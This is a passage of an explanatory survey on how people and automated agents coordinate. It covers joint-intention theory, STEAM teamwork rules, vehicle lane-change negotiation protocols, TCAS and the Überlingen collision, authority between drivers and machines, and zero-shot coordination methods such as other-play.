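- **Achieved.** If the merging vehicle is an automated lorry, its sensors may show that the trailer is fully in the lane before she can judge this for herself. She brakes for longer than she needs to.

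She may also misread a harmless change. If the car slows slightly on a rough patch, she may think it has abandoned the plan, and so close the gap. With a joint persistent goal, she would assume the plan still stood until she heard otherwise. This assumption can only be a default on the road, because a message can get lost and she has to avoid a crash whatever they had agreed.

Levesque and colleagues argue that it is rational to keep working even when a partner may already have given up, because the partner is committed to telling the others if the work has become pointless. Few joint projects would survive if everyone quit as soon as they suspected a partner had.

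As they acknowledge, their definition has a weakness because it assumes that the partners can always reach the right mutual belief in the end. Mutual belief is difficult to establish for much the same reason that the generals in the coordinated attack problem could not get common knowledge from messages that might get lost.

*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows that partners often need less than common belief. In its example, rescuers enter a collapsed building and secure the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it takes almost eight. By then the rescuers may have stopped believing that it will come. A robot that required common belief would conclude that the joint plan no longer held, and everyone would wait a week for heavier machinery.

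Friedenberg and Halpern argue that it is enough for each agent to have the right beliefs when it acts. While the rescuers were securing the roof, they believed that the robot would do its part, and when the robot starts work, it believes that they did theirs expecting this. Friedenberg and Halpern call this "action-stamped" common belief. They prove that it holds exactly when every agent acts only if it believes that all will do their parts at the right time. Agents that have to act simultaneously still need ordinary common belief. The merge is between these two cases, because the driver makes room before the car moves over but has to keep the gap open while it does so, and their actions partly overlap.

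### Plans with gaps in them

Two agents can commit to the same goal and still get in each other's way, because the goal doesn't determine how to reach it. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this problem with the theory of SharedPlans. For example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Neither needs to know the other's full recipe, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time. They both need to know the details of the dessert recipe.

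According to Grosz and Kraus, a group has a collaborative plan for an action if its members have:

- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of smaller actions that together amount to the whole, although the recipe may still be incomplete;
- individual intentions that the group carry out the action, and that the others succeed in their parts of it;
- individual or collaborative plans for the smaller actions.

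The intentions in the second item differ from ordinary intentions to act. Dan intends *to* make lasagna, but he intends *that* Kate's appetizer succeed, and this may lead him to leave her the large pan. Like Bratman's theory, this account requires no irreducible group intention. Grosz and Kraus argue that agents who meet their specification will also show the three features Bratman attributes to shared cooperative activity.

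The theory mainly adds a careful treatment of incomplete plans. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without having found a recipe, and she and Dan may not yet know who will whip the cream. They have a partial SharedPlan, which they can fill in as they cook. If a step fails, the plan becomes less complete and they have to revise it. They can also contract out a step, so Dan might get someone else to make part of the lasagna. Most real projects work like this. For example, a programmer and several coding agents could agree on a new feature long before they know which files it will affect.

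All this makes the theory complicated. Grosz and Kraus intend it as a specification for people who design agents, not as a program to run directly.

### STEAM: joint intentions in software

The computer scientist Milind Tambe built such a design in the 1990s, after his simulated helicopter pilots had kept failing in military training exercises. The pilots coordinated by following plans that programmers had written for particular situations, and the programmers could fix each failure only after seeing it. In one run, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

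*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) presented an alternative called STEAM, a set of about 300 general teamwork rules that each agent carries. STEAM is built on the joint persistent goal and arranges joint intentions in a hierarchy that resembles a partial SharedPlan. For example, the joint intention to carry out the mission contains a joint intention to engage the enemy, which contains each pilot's own intention to fire.

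In STEAM, the leader starts a team activity by broadcasting a request. The others confirm in turn, and nobody begins until all have confirmed. A member who disagrees follows the leader's choice, because STEAM has no means of negotiation. To end the activity, an agent has to update the team's shared beliefs, so a pilot who sees tanks on the route announces them before turning away. The message includes the tanks' position, because the others need it for the next step.

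STEAM also represents how a team activity depends on its members' roles. If scouting needs both a scout and a waiting company, losing the only scout makes the activity impossible. The others then look for a replacement with the right abilities and no critical duties elsewhere. If they can't find one, they return to base together.

Announcing everything would flood the radio and could reveal the team's position to an enemy. STEAM agents therefore weigh each message. Let τ be the probability that the teammates do not already know a fact, Cmt the penalty if the team miscoordinates because they don't know it, and Cc the cost of the message. If the agent stays silent, the expected loss is τ × Cmt. If it speaks, it pays Cc. It therefore sends the message only if

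τ × Cmt > Cc.

Suppose sending a message loses 2 points and miscoordinating loses 50. If there is a 10% chance that the others have missed the tanks, the expected loss from silence is 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, so the pilot should speak. If the tanks are in plain view and the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is 1 point and the pilot should stay silent. If the enemy is listening and a message loses 8 points, silence is better even at 10%.

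The pilot may also be unsure whether the tanks are a reason to abandon the route. Let δ be the probability that they are, and Cn the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The rule becomes δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn. With the original costs, a 10% chance that the others have missed the tanks, δ = 0.5 and a nuisance cost of 10, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 7, so the pilot should not tell the team to abandon the route. STEAM also has a milder message that warns of a possible threat and has no nuisance cost.

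These numbers are only illustrative. STEAM used rough values such as "low" and "high", and programmers supplied the costs. To estimate τ, it assumed that teammates in the same place can all see the same things. That assumption is reasonable for identical simulated helicopters but much less so for a mixed team. An automated car that assumed the driver could see whatever its own sensors detected would stay silent too often.

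Tambe tried STEAM in three simulated domains:

| Domain | Largest team | STEAM rules used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: helicopters scout and attack an enemy position | 8 | 283 (first use) | Almost all earlier teamwork failures disappeared in benchmark runs |
| Transport: escorts protect helicopters carrying troops | 16 | 283 (all reused) | No new coordination rules needed |
| RoboCup: simulated football | 11 | 110 (38% reused) | Easily beat the winner of the 1996 pre-RoboCup competition |

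The helicopter teams also took part in about ten larger exercises, where experienced human pilots set the missions and judged the results favourably. Football was harder because the players could not reliably recognise what their teammates were doing, which made many of the rules about roles unusable.

Tambe tested the communication rule by comparing three versions of a four-helicopter team under six conditions, such as poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. "Balanced" agents used the rule, "cautious" agents always communicated, and "reckless" agents communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team needed 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed, and in the baseline condition it got stuck on the way to the battle position because no agent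 sent a crucial message. With more than six agents, the cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could not run in real time.

In one Transport scenario the reckless team did succeed with only one or two messages, which suggests that the balanced team sent more than it needed to. But when the transports arrived late at the meeting point, only the balanced team coped.

The experiments are good evidence that a general duty to inform teammates can replace a lot of special-purpose coordination code, and that agents can be selective in applying that duty. They are weaker evidence about teams that include people, because every agent was software with the same teamwork rules, and a person might not know or follow those rules.

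### Do these accounts ask too much?

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill has argued against Bratman's account by pointing out that young children cooperate before they understand much about other minds. People also cooperate when they have hardly any time to form nested beliefs about a partner's intentions, as when someone catches the other end of a falling table.

Bratman replies that people can meet his complicated conditions tacitly. A person may consciously think only "we're doing this", while being disposed to keep track of the partner and to be annoyed with themselves for letting the partner down. He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, so other mechanisms may also make it possible. This is a fair defence, but it limits what engineers can learn from the theory, because a robot that does not meet the conditions may still be acting jointly with a person.

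Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, try to define acting jointly in terms of collective goals, without naming particular mental states. Roughly, two people pushing a stalled car have a collective goal if their pushes together aim at moving it, whatever goes on in their heads. This suits machines, since an observer can ask what a robot's movements contribute to without deciding whether the robot has intentions. But a collective goal alone does not seem to include any duty to tell, so it would not have required the helicopter commander to go back for his company.

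Friedenberg and Halpern's condition is also fairly minimal, because it concerns what partners will do and not why. They accept the philosopher Olle Blomberg's argument that people can act together even if one wrongly thinks the other has a different purpose. But beliefs still matter in their account. In one of their examples, two incompetent robbers break into the same bank on the same day. Each knows how to disable only half of the security systems, and by luck the halves are different. Friedenberg and Halpern do not count this as joint behaviour, even though the result depends on both robbers, because neither knows the other is there.

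In practice, setting up a joint intention also takes time. In STEAM, a team of eight needs at least eight broadcasts to set one up, which may be too many when a car has six seconds to merge. STEAM can sometimes skip the exchange, such as when the same team has just finished one step together and there is only one possible next step. Training can also replace much of this communication. Firefighters can begin clearing a building before they know who else is coming, because they have learned the same procedures.

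Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argue that acting jointly takes effort but makes a team more robust to failures and misunderstandings. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the task. Two drivers who are strangers and meet at a merge will probably never meet again, and if their plan fails, one of them can usually just brake. In a convoy or a project that lasts for months, a partner who drops out without telling anyone can waste far more of the others' effort than sending a message would have taken.

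## How are conflicts between plans resolved?

Teammates can agree to act together without settling whose plan to follow when their plans conflict. In Tambe's simulated helicopter teams, a pilot who disagreed followed the leader. The driver and the automated car on the slip road have no leader and must decide within six seconds who goes first.

### Goals, resources and beliefs

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, distinguish conflicts between people and machines by what clashes. If two agents control the height of an aircraft at 4,000 feet, and one is trying to reach 6,000 feet and the other 2,000, their goals contradict each other. Agents with compatible goals can still compete for a resource, as when a climb and a turn together need more thrust than the engines can give. Agents can also share a goal but disagree about the facts. If both are aiming for 5,000 feet,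 but one puts the aircraft's height at 6,000 and the other at 4,000, the first will descend and the second will climb.

The merge is mainly a conflict over a resource, because both vehicles need the same piece of lane. It becomes a conflict of goals if the driver is determined to let nobody in, and a conflict of beliefs if the car's planner finds a gap that she thinks is too small. The difference matters because the remedies differ. A longer slip road would ease the competition for space, and a better measurement would settle the size of the gap, but neither would change the mind of a driver who insists on staying ahead. (When goals differ, each side may also gain by exaggerating how urgent its own need is.)

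Conflicts of belief are easy to miss, since everyone involved may be acting sensibly. In July 2011 a team from Onera, the French aerospace laboratory, was testing an unmanned helicopter called Ressac. It was flying itself to its first waypoint when rain started, so the safety pilot took over. While bringing it in to land, he happened to pass over that waypoint, so the software moved on to the next phase of the plan. When the rain stopped, the pilot handed control back, and the operators expected the helicopter to fly to the first waypoint. When it headed for the second instead, they thought it was malfunctioning and were alarmed.

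An MD-88 airliner surprised its crew in a similar way. The pilot had set a target altitude, and just before the aircraft reached it, the autopilot switched to the mode that levels the aircraft off. The pilot then selected a different climb mode. This cancelled the levelling-off without his realising it, and the aircraft climbed past the target.

Pizziol and colleagues suggest that designers either stop each agent from making such a change alone or have the system inform the other agent whenever a change happens. Informing the other agent is less reliable when that agent is a person, who may miss or misread the message.

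### What agents do about interference

In Hoc's account of cooperation, agents interfere with each other over procedures as well as goals and resources. *Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety* reports an example from a test-track experiment, in which a car steered itself while the driver controlled the speed. The driver and the car had the same goal of staying in the lane, but they interfered with each other in bends.

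Rauffet, citing Hoc, writes that agents can detect, resolve or anticipate interference. The driver detects it when she sees the car heading for the space in front of her. To resolve it, one of them speeds up, slows down or gives up the place. A driver who knows the junction may anticipate the interference and avoid it by moving to the outer lane half a kilometre earlier. Anticipation usually takes the least effort, but it requires a forecast of what the other agent will do.

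Hoc's list also includes creating interference, for instance by disagreeing. Two pilots who question each other's reasoning slow each other down a little, but they also catch mistakes. A machine that never interfered with its teammates couldn't provide this kind of mutual checking.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

Once a conflict has arisen, agents can negotiate or apply a fixed priority rule, such as "the vehicle ahead goes first". They can also rely on a mediator, such as a roadside unit or an air traffic controller, to review both plans and work out a solution. Or one agent can command the other, as a driver does when she overrides her car's lane-keeping system.

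| Method | Speed | Information needed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority rule | Immediate, with no messages | The rule, and the facts that decide who has priority | The agents apply different rules, or no rule fits the situation |
| Negotiation | Half a second to a second to agree, then several seconds to act | Each other's plans, and whether the partner can comply | A partner does not answer, or the traffic changes after the agreement |
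| Mediator | Depends on the connection and on how soon the mediator notices | Both agents' plans, in one place | The mediator has an incomplete or late picture, or loses contact |
| Command by one party | Fast once the order is given | Enough for one agent to decide for both | The order is wrong, or both agents believe they are in command |

Häfner, Ott and Schmitt (2023), in *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers*, argue that vehicles should finish negotiating in less than a second, before the traffic has changed too much. They distinguish implicit from explicit negotiation. In implicit negotiation, a car broadcasts its desired path and checks whether another car changes course to make room. This takes few messages, but the first car has to guess whether the change was a response to its broadcast. In explicit negotiation, the vehicles agree on a specific manoeuvre. Häfner and colleagues expect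 roadside equipment to remain a supplement to onboard computers, because vehicles cannot rely on a wireless connection.

Negotiation also gives each participant a way to obstruct the others. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) considers attackers who never answer requests, who report a vehicle wider than the lane, or who reserve the road for a manoeuvre lasting more than a minute. Receivers can reject implausible widths and durations. Failure to answer is harder to deal with because a vehicle may have an innocent reason for not replying. The paper proposes collecting evidence that the vehicle can send messages and chooses not to take part.

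Timers keep agents from waiting forever, but they can also expire too early. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) revises a protocol in which a vehicle's permission to cross a junction expired after a set time. A vehicle that had to stop halfway could lose its permission while still blocking the junction. In the revised version, the vehicle releases its permission explicitly.

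### A lane change, message by message

The most detailed recent protocols come from a group at Miguel Hernández University in Spain and Toyota. Suppose the vehicle in the motorway lane is also automated, since the standards leave out cars that a person is driving. The negotiation then goes as follows:

1. **Intent.** From the planned paths that both vehicles broadcast, the merging car predicts the next five seconds. It starts a negotiation only if it would benefit from changing lanes, cannot do so comfortably without help, and could do so if the other vehicle slowed down gently.
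2. **Request.** The merging car sends a request every 100 milliseconds. It identifies both vehicles and the manoeuvre, and gives the time when the negotiation started and the time when the manoeuvre should finish.
3. **Response.** To accept, the other vehicle replies every 100 milliseconds. There is no message for "no". A vehicle that refuses simply sends its next ordinary intent message within 100 milliseconds, and the merging car treats this as a refusal.
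4. **Confirmation.** The merging car confirms, and goes on confirming every 100 milliseconds to show that the manoeuvre is still under way.
5. **Status.** The other vehicle now brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second, holds its new speed, and sends status messages at the same rate. Five seconds after it starts braking, it is 9 metres further back than it would otherwise have been.
6. **Finish.** The merging car moves over once the gap is large enough, and the exchange ends.

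The vehicles give up if they have not agreed within a second (half a second in one version), or if the lane change is not complete three seconds after it should have been. The whole process can therefore take eight seconds, which is longer than the merging car has before its slip road ends, so the car would have to send its request earlier.

In simulations, the vehicles almost always agree on a lane change. Most failures come afterwards, when the traffic ahead changes and the lane change no longer makes sense. Better forecasts help, and *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) reports far fewer failures when vehicles knew each other's planned paths. However, the simulations make agreement easy because vehicles do not hold out for a better deal and cannot start a negotiation while another is under way within 400 or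 500 metres.

### Choosing another partner, or calling it off

In most earlier protocols, the merging car can ask only the vehicle directly behind the space it wants. If that vehicle is going too fast to slow down gently, the car has to wait. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* describes a car that also considers the second, third and fourth vehicles back. The car checks them in order and sends a request only to the first one that could make room without braking hard. The messages stay the same, so the change needs no new protocol.

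In the simulations, 70–80% of the negotiations still involved the nearest vehicle and 20–30% the second. The third accounted for about 0.5%, and the fourth was never needed. A gap that opens far back seldom reaches the merging car within the five seconds the car can predict. When a stationary obstacle blocked a lane, the third vehicle's share rose to only about 1%. The cars negotiated more often than before and succeeded about as often per attempt, so they completed more lane changes. Considering a second vehicle therefore brings nearly all the benefit.

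A vehicle also needs a way to end a manoeuvre that has become pointless. The SAE standard for these messages mentions cancellation but leaves the details to developers. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) specifies them. When the merging car no longer has a reason to change lanes, it sends a cancellation every 100 milliseconds until the other vehicle answers with an ordinary intent message or time runs out. The other vehicle stops making room as soon as it receives the cancellation. This resembles the duty, in theories of joint intention, to tell one's partners when a shared goal has become irrelevant.

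Cancellation halved the average time vehicles spent on unsuccessful negotiations and manoeuvres. In medium and heavy traffic, the vehicles made 20–30% more attempts, but successes rose by only 5–7% at densities of 20 to 35 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Many of the additional attempts were also cancelled. One likely reason is that the incentive to change lanes can disappear and return within seconds, so the rule may also cancel some manoeuvres that would have succeeded.

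### When both drivers lead, or neither does

The human driver at the merge cannot use these protocols. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) studies what happens without such messages. Many planners at the time treated an encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower makes the best of it. Suppose going first is worth 1 to either the car or the driver, and giving way is worth 0. Whoever leads then goes first, and the other yields. Either outcome is fine, but the game does not determine who leads.

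Geary and colleagues simulated two cars side by side, one of which needed to change lanes, and recorded each failure as 10 seconds. The manoeuvre took an average of 6.25 seconds when both planners treated the lane-changing car as the leader, and 4.87 seconds when both treated the other car as the leader. When each car planned as the leader, they almost always failed to finish safely, and the average rose to 9.89 seconds. When each planned as the follower, they failed every time.

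Consideration for others can break the tie. Let α be the weight that a driver gives to the other's reward, from 0 (completely selfish) to 1 (completely altruistic):

value = (1 − α) × own reward + α × the other's reward.

Going first is then worth 1 − α and yielding is worth α, so a driver with α below ½ prefers to go first. Two drivers conflict if their α values are both below ½ or both above it. If every combination is equally likely, they conflict half the time.

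Geary and colleagues propose "augmented altruism", in which each driver also takes the other's consideration into account. If the drivers' weights are α₁ and α₂ and their rewards are r₁ and r₂, the value for the first driver is

[(1 − α₁)r₁ + α₁(1 − α₂)r₂] / (1 − α₁α₂).

Augmented altruism reduces the share of pairs in conflict from 50% to about 39%, but the remaining conflicts are worse. Under the simpler rule, both members want to go first in a quarter of pairs, and both want to yield in another quarter. Under augmented altruism, there are no pairs in which both want to yield, but both want to go first in about 39% of pairs. For example, if both have an α of 0.8, each values going first at 0.56 and yielding at 0.44. If both act on that preference, they could collide, whereas two that both yield would only delay each other.

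Eleven people then drove a simulated car with a keyboard, producing more than 1,400 trajectories. Geary and colleagues told them to drive either "as if in a rush" or "considerately", and secretly set the automated car to be aggressive or passive. Considerate participants let the automated car go ahead. Participants in a rush got ahead of a passive car but crashed into an aggressive one. In four more trials, each participant heard that the car was more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than they were. The car behaved the same way in all four, but participants merged behind it when they believed it was more aggressive than they were, and in front of it otherwise.

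The study shows that people's beliefs about an automated car can change what they do, even when the car is the same. It is weak evidence for augmented altruism, because a completely selfish driver would also drop behind a car that seemed unlikely to yield. The participants were also told whether to be considerate, and they drove at about 18 kilometres an hour with no risk of injury. In the later work on connected vehicles, the vehicles avoid the problem by agreeing on their roles through messages.

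### How TCAS II coordinates two aircraft

For decades, airliners have carried TCAS II, a system that works with pilots to resolve conflicts in seconds. It warns them of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, tells them to climb or descend. It operates independently of air traffic control. According to slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it tracks aircraft within 14 nautical miles, repeats its calculations every second, and has been compulsory in US airspace since 1994 for turbine-engined airliners with more than 30 passenger seats.

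The system first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". Two aircraft that both climbed would gain nothing, so their units coordinate over a data link:

1. The unit that first selects a direction, say upwards, sends the other a message that rules out passing above it.
2. The other unit checks for such a message before choosing, and so selects downwards.
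3. If both units happen to choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher address reverses its choice. (Every aircraft's transponder has a unique address.)

This combines an exchange of messages with a fixed priority rule. Neither unit can reject or negotiate, and either aircraft can climb as long as the other doesn't. However, the units coordinate only with each other, not with the air traffic controller, and the pilots still have to carry out the advisories.

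### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a working TCAS. The events come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report of the German federal accident investigators:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
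| 21:34:49 | The controller, who has noticed the conflict late, tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and switched off the autopilot about two seconds after it sounded, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb". Another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller was busy with another aircraft.

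The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had relied only on TCAS or only on the controller. TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, while the controller told the Tupolev to descend and expected the Boeing to stay level. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Neither crew knew that the other was following a different source.

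The crews also had no common rule about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU noted that TCAS was designed for crews to always follow its resolution advisories, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were ambiguous, and national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. US rules already put TCAS first. The missing rule was not the only cause, as the investigators also criticised the training and safety management at Skyguide, the Swiss company that controlled air traffic in the area.

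Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes an earlier warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board came within about 35 feet of each other. Both had received correct advisories, but a trainee controller had given one of them a conflicting instruction.

ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory from the collision avoidance system even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot has reported the advisory, the controller must stop giving instructions that would change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. These rules settle in advance when the controller has authority and when the system does, so the crew doesn't have to choose between them in a few seconds.

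Engineers also changed the system so that it depended less on perfect compliance. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, version 7.1 improved the logic for reversing an advisory when one aircraft manoeuvres against its instructions and both move in the same direction. It also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly. Pilots still make some mistakes even with a clear rule. In one serious incident, a crew began to follow its advisory and then went back to the controller's instructions.

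### Who has the final say?

A person and an AI system that control the same vehicle need a similar rule of precedence. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines authority by what one agent can do with a resource at another's expense. An agent may be able to use the resource when it is free, take it from the other agent, or prevent the other from taking it back. If each can take it from the other, they may do so indefinitely.

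Their experiment with a ground robot shows how this can happen. Thirteen people each took manual control of the robot to identify a target. The experimenters then simulated a battery failure, which made the robot start driving back to base. The screen showed this in three places, but nine of the thirteen were so focused on the video of the target that they missed all three. They kept trying to steer towards the target while the robot tried to return to base.

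In a second experiment, the system replaced the video for four seconds with a message about the battery. Nine of eleven people immediately let the robot return. The other two understood the message but thought they had enough time to finish. The message had resolved the conflict of belief, leaving a disagreement about the risk. The groups were small and worked with a single scenario, but the results suggest that adding more alarms may not help a person who is already ignoring three.

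The case for giving people the final say rests partly on responsibility. Inagaki (2011) points out in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* that the Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. It would be odd to blame a driver for something she could not prevent. A machine may also misread a situation, and Tessier and Dehais add that people have to deal with circumstances the machine's designers did not foresee. If only the machine can decide when to hand over control, a person who sees it making a mistake cannot step in.

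Inagaki argues for machine override because warnings are not always enough. A warning leaves the decision with the driver, who may have too little time to react, be distracted, or dismiss the warning for a reason that seems sensible to her. He therefore proposes layers of assistance. The system first helps the driver see the situation, then warns her, and acts by itself only if she does not respond or hardly any time is left.

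When the system does act, designers can choose between "soft" protection, which the driver can override, and "hard" protection, which she cannot. Drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it may fail to prevent their mistakes. With hard protection, nobody can correct the system if its sensors are wrong. The choice depends on which error is more likely and which does more harm. For example, a car that brakes for an obstacle that is not there may cause a rear-end collision, while a driver who overrides necessary braking may hit a pedestrian.

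Regulators have also worried that drivers would stop paying attention if a car could save them. In Japan, this concern led developers to design early automatic braking systems to reduce the damage from a collision rather than avoid it. Inagaki thinks the worry is exaggerated for emergency systems. A driver who relies on cruise control gets time to relax, whereas one who relies on emergency braking gains only a few seconds and risks her life. This argument is reasonable for the emergency itself, but a driver who trusts the brakes could still look at her phone more often during the rest of the journey.

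Having the final say also helps people little if they cannot use it. In the test-track experiment with automatic steering, drivers had difficulty returning to manual control when the device reached its limits. One alternative is to let the driver and the car steer together all the time and to vary how much influence each has. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* finds that such systems produce fewer conflicts at the steering wheel if they include a model of how the driver steers. Most of the tests with drivers took place in simulators, and few in real vehicles.

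## Can partners share a strategy without agreeing on it first?

Pilots now follow their collision avoidance system rather than the controller, and the rule works because every crew knows it before take-off. A strategy like this, which computer scientists call a *policy*, links whatever an agent observes to what it does, so unlike a plan for one occasion, it also covers situations nobody foresaw.

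A driver and an automated car can merge without exchanging messages if their policies are compatible. The difficulty is that strangers have had no chance to discuss their policies, so they need some other way to arrive at compatible ones.

### Agreement, training and convention

The most direct way for partners to share a strategy is to agree on it beforehand. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints, so many agree in advance what each hint will mean. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) compare this to a casual football match, where teammates may decide who plays in goal before they start. An agent could also publish its decision rule and let others adjust to it.

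Partners can instead train together until their actions fit together, without anyone stating a rule. Rowing crews do this, and so do AI agents that play a game millions of times with copies of themselves. The strategy they learn may be useless with new partners.

Finally, partners who have never met can rely on a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in *Convention* (1969). In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got an engaged tone, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. For Lewis, a rule like this is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Another rule must also have been able to work as well, and all this must be common knowledge.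 Driving on the right is a convention in this sense, and driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it.

A convention can start with an option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points and pointed out that they often let people coordinate the first time they face a problem. When he asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they had not arranged a place or time, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which two people win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Random choices would match once in a hundred attempts, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

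Which strategy stands out depends on what the partners have in common. At the merge, "whoever is ahead goes first" may seem obvious to a driver, but a car's planner trained in simulation may be no more likely to choose it than "the main lane goes first".

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a small game to show how training can go wrong. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the other. The players can't tell the nine apart by label or position.

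An agent that trains by self-play controls both players. Once one copy leans towards, say, lever 4, the other does best by pulling lever 4 too, and they soon earn 1 point every time. A second developer's agent may settle on lever 7 in the same way. Both agents score perfectly in training but earn nothing when paired with each other. Two strangers who each choose a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points, whereas they get 0.9 points if both pull the one lever that differs from the rest.

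More generally, suppose each player pulls the odd lever with probability *p* and otherwise chooses among the other nine at random. Their expected score is

0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9.

This is 0.11 when *p* is 0, about 0.25 when *p* is one half, and 0.9 when *p* is 1. Self-play never leads to *p* = 1, because an agent whose partner pulls lever 4 would earn nothing by switching to the odd lever alone, and even if both switched, they would get 0.9 points instead of 1.

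Other-play changes the training so that the agent cannot count on this:

1. The designers list the game's symmetries, meaning all the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. They can shuffle the nine 1-point levers freely, but the 0.9 lever always stays distinct because of its payoff.
2. In every training round, the program gives each player its own random relabelling. The lever that one player sees as number 4 may be number 7 for the other.
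3. The agent learns whatever earns the most under these conditions. "Pull lever 4" now succeeds only one time in nine, while "pull the odd one out" always succeeds.

Other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over random relabellings φ, where *J* is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the joint policy π. Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues prove that if one agent uses other-play, its partner cannot do better than to use it too.

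So the players don't need to agree on a lever, but their developers still have to agree on a training method. This is much less to agree on, because the same method can work for games that nobody has thought of yet.

Other-play requires designers to know the symmetries beforehand, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in a cooking game these differ between kitchens. Several policies can also be equally good under other-play but not work with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) finds this in a two-stage lever game and adds a rule for breaking such ties.

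### Two kinds of stranger

The lever game is an example of *zero-shot coordination*. Hu and colleagues define this as a setting where agents train separately, see none of each other's behaviour before they meet, and keep their policies fixed afterwards. Each agent can assume that the other also trained to work with strangers. Hu and colleagues give the example of cars from different manufacturers that meet in traffic.

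In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent joins teammates who may not have prepared to work with it, and it usually has to learn their abilities and habits while working with them. Examples include a robot that joins an existing football team and an automated car among human drivers who were not trained to coordinate with it.

Later researchers often also use "zero-shot coordination" to describe play with people. A fixed policy can still respond to a partner during a game, since it may contain rules such as "if the other player goes left, go right". To measure how well agents play with unfamiliar partners, researchers compare the agents' self-play score with their *cross-play* score, measured by pairing agents from separate training runs.

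### Cooking with people

Most experiments with human partners use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. They have to divide the work and avoid walking into each other.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the game to this research. They trained some agents by self-play, others in a population of AI agents, and a third type with a model that imitated recorded games between people. Sixty people then played in five kitchen layouts, each person with only one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored highest in three layouts and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Overall, they did significantly better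 than the self-play agents (*p* = 0.01) and the population agents (*p* < 0.01).

In one layout, a ring-shaped corridor, players can walk clockwise or anticlockwise, and either works if both do the same. The self-play agents usually expected one direction, so they kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. People also learned to work around an agent's habits, which probably made the self-play agents look better than they were.

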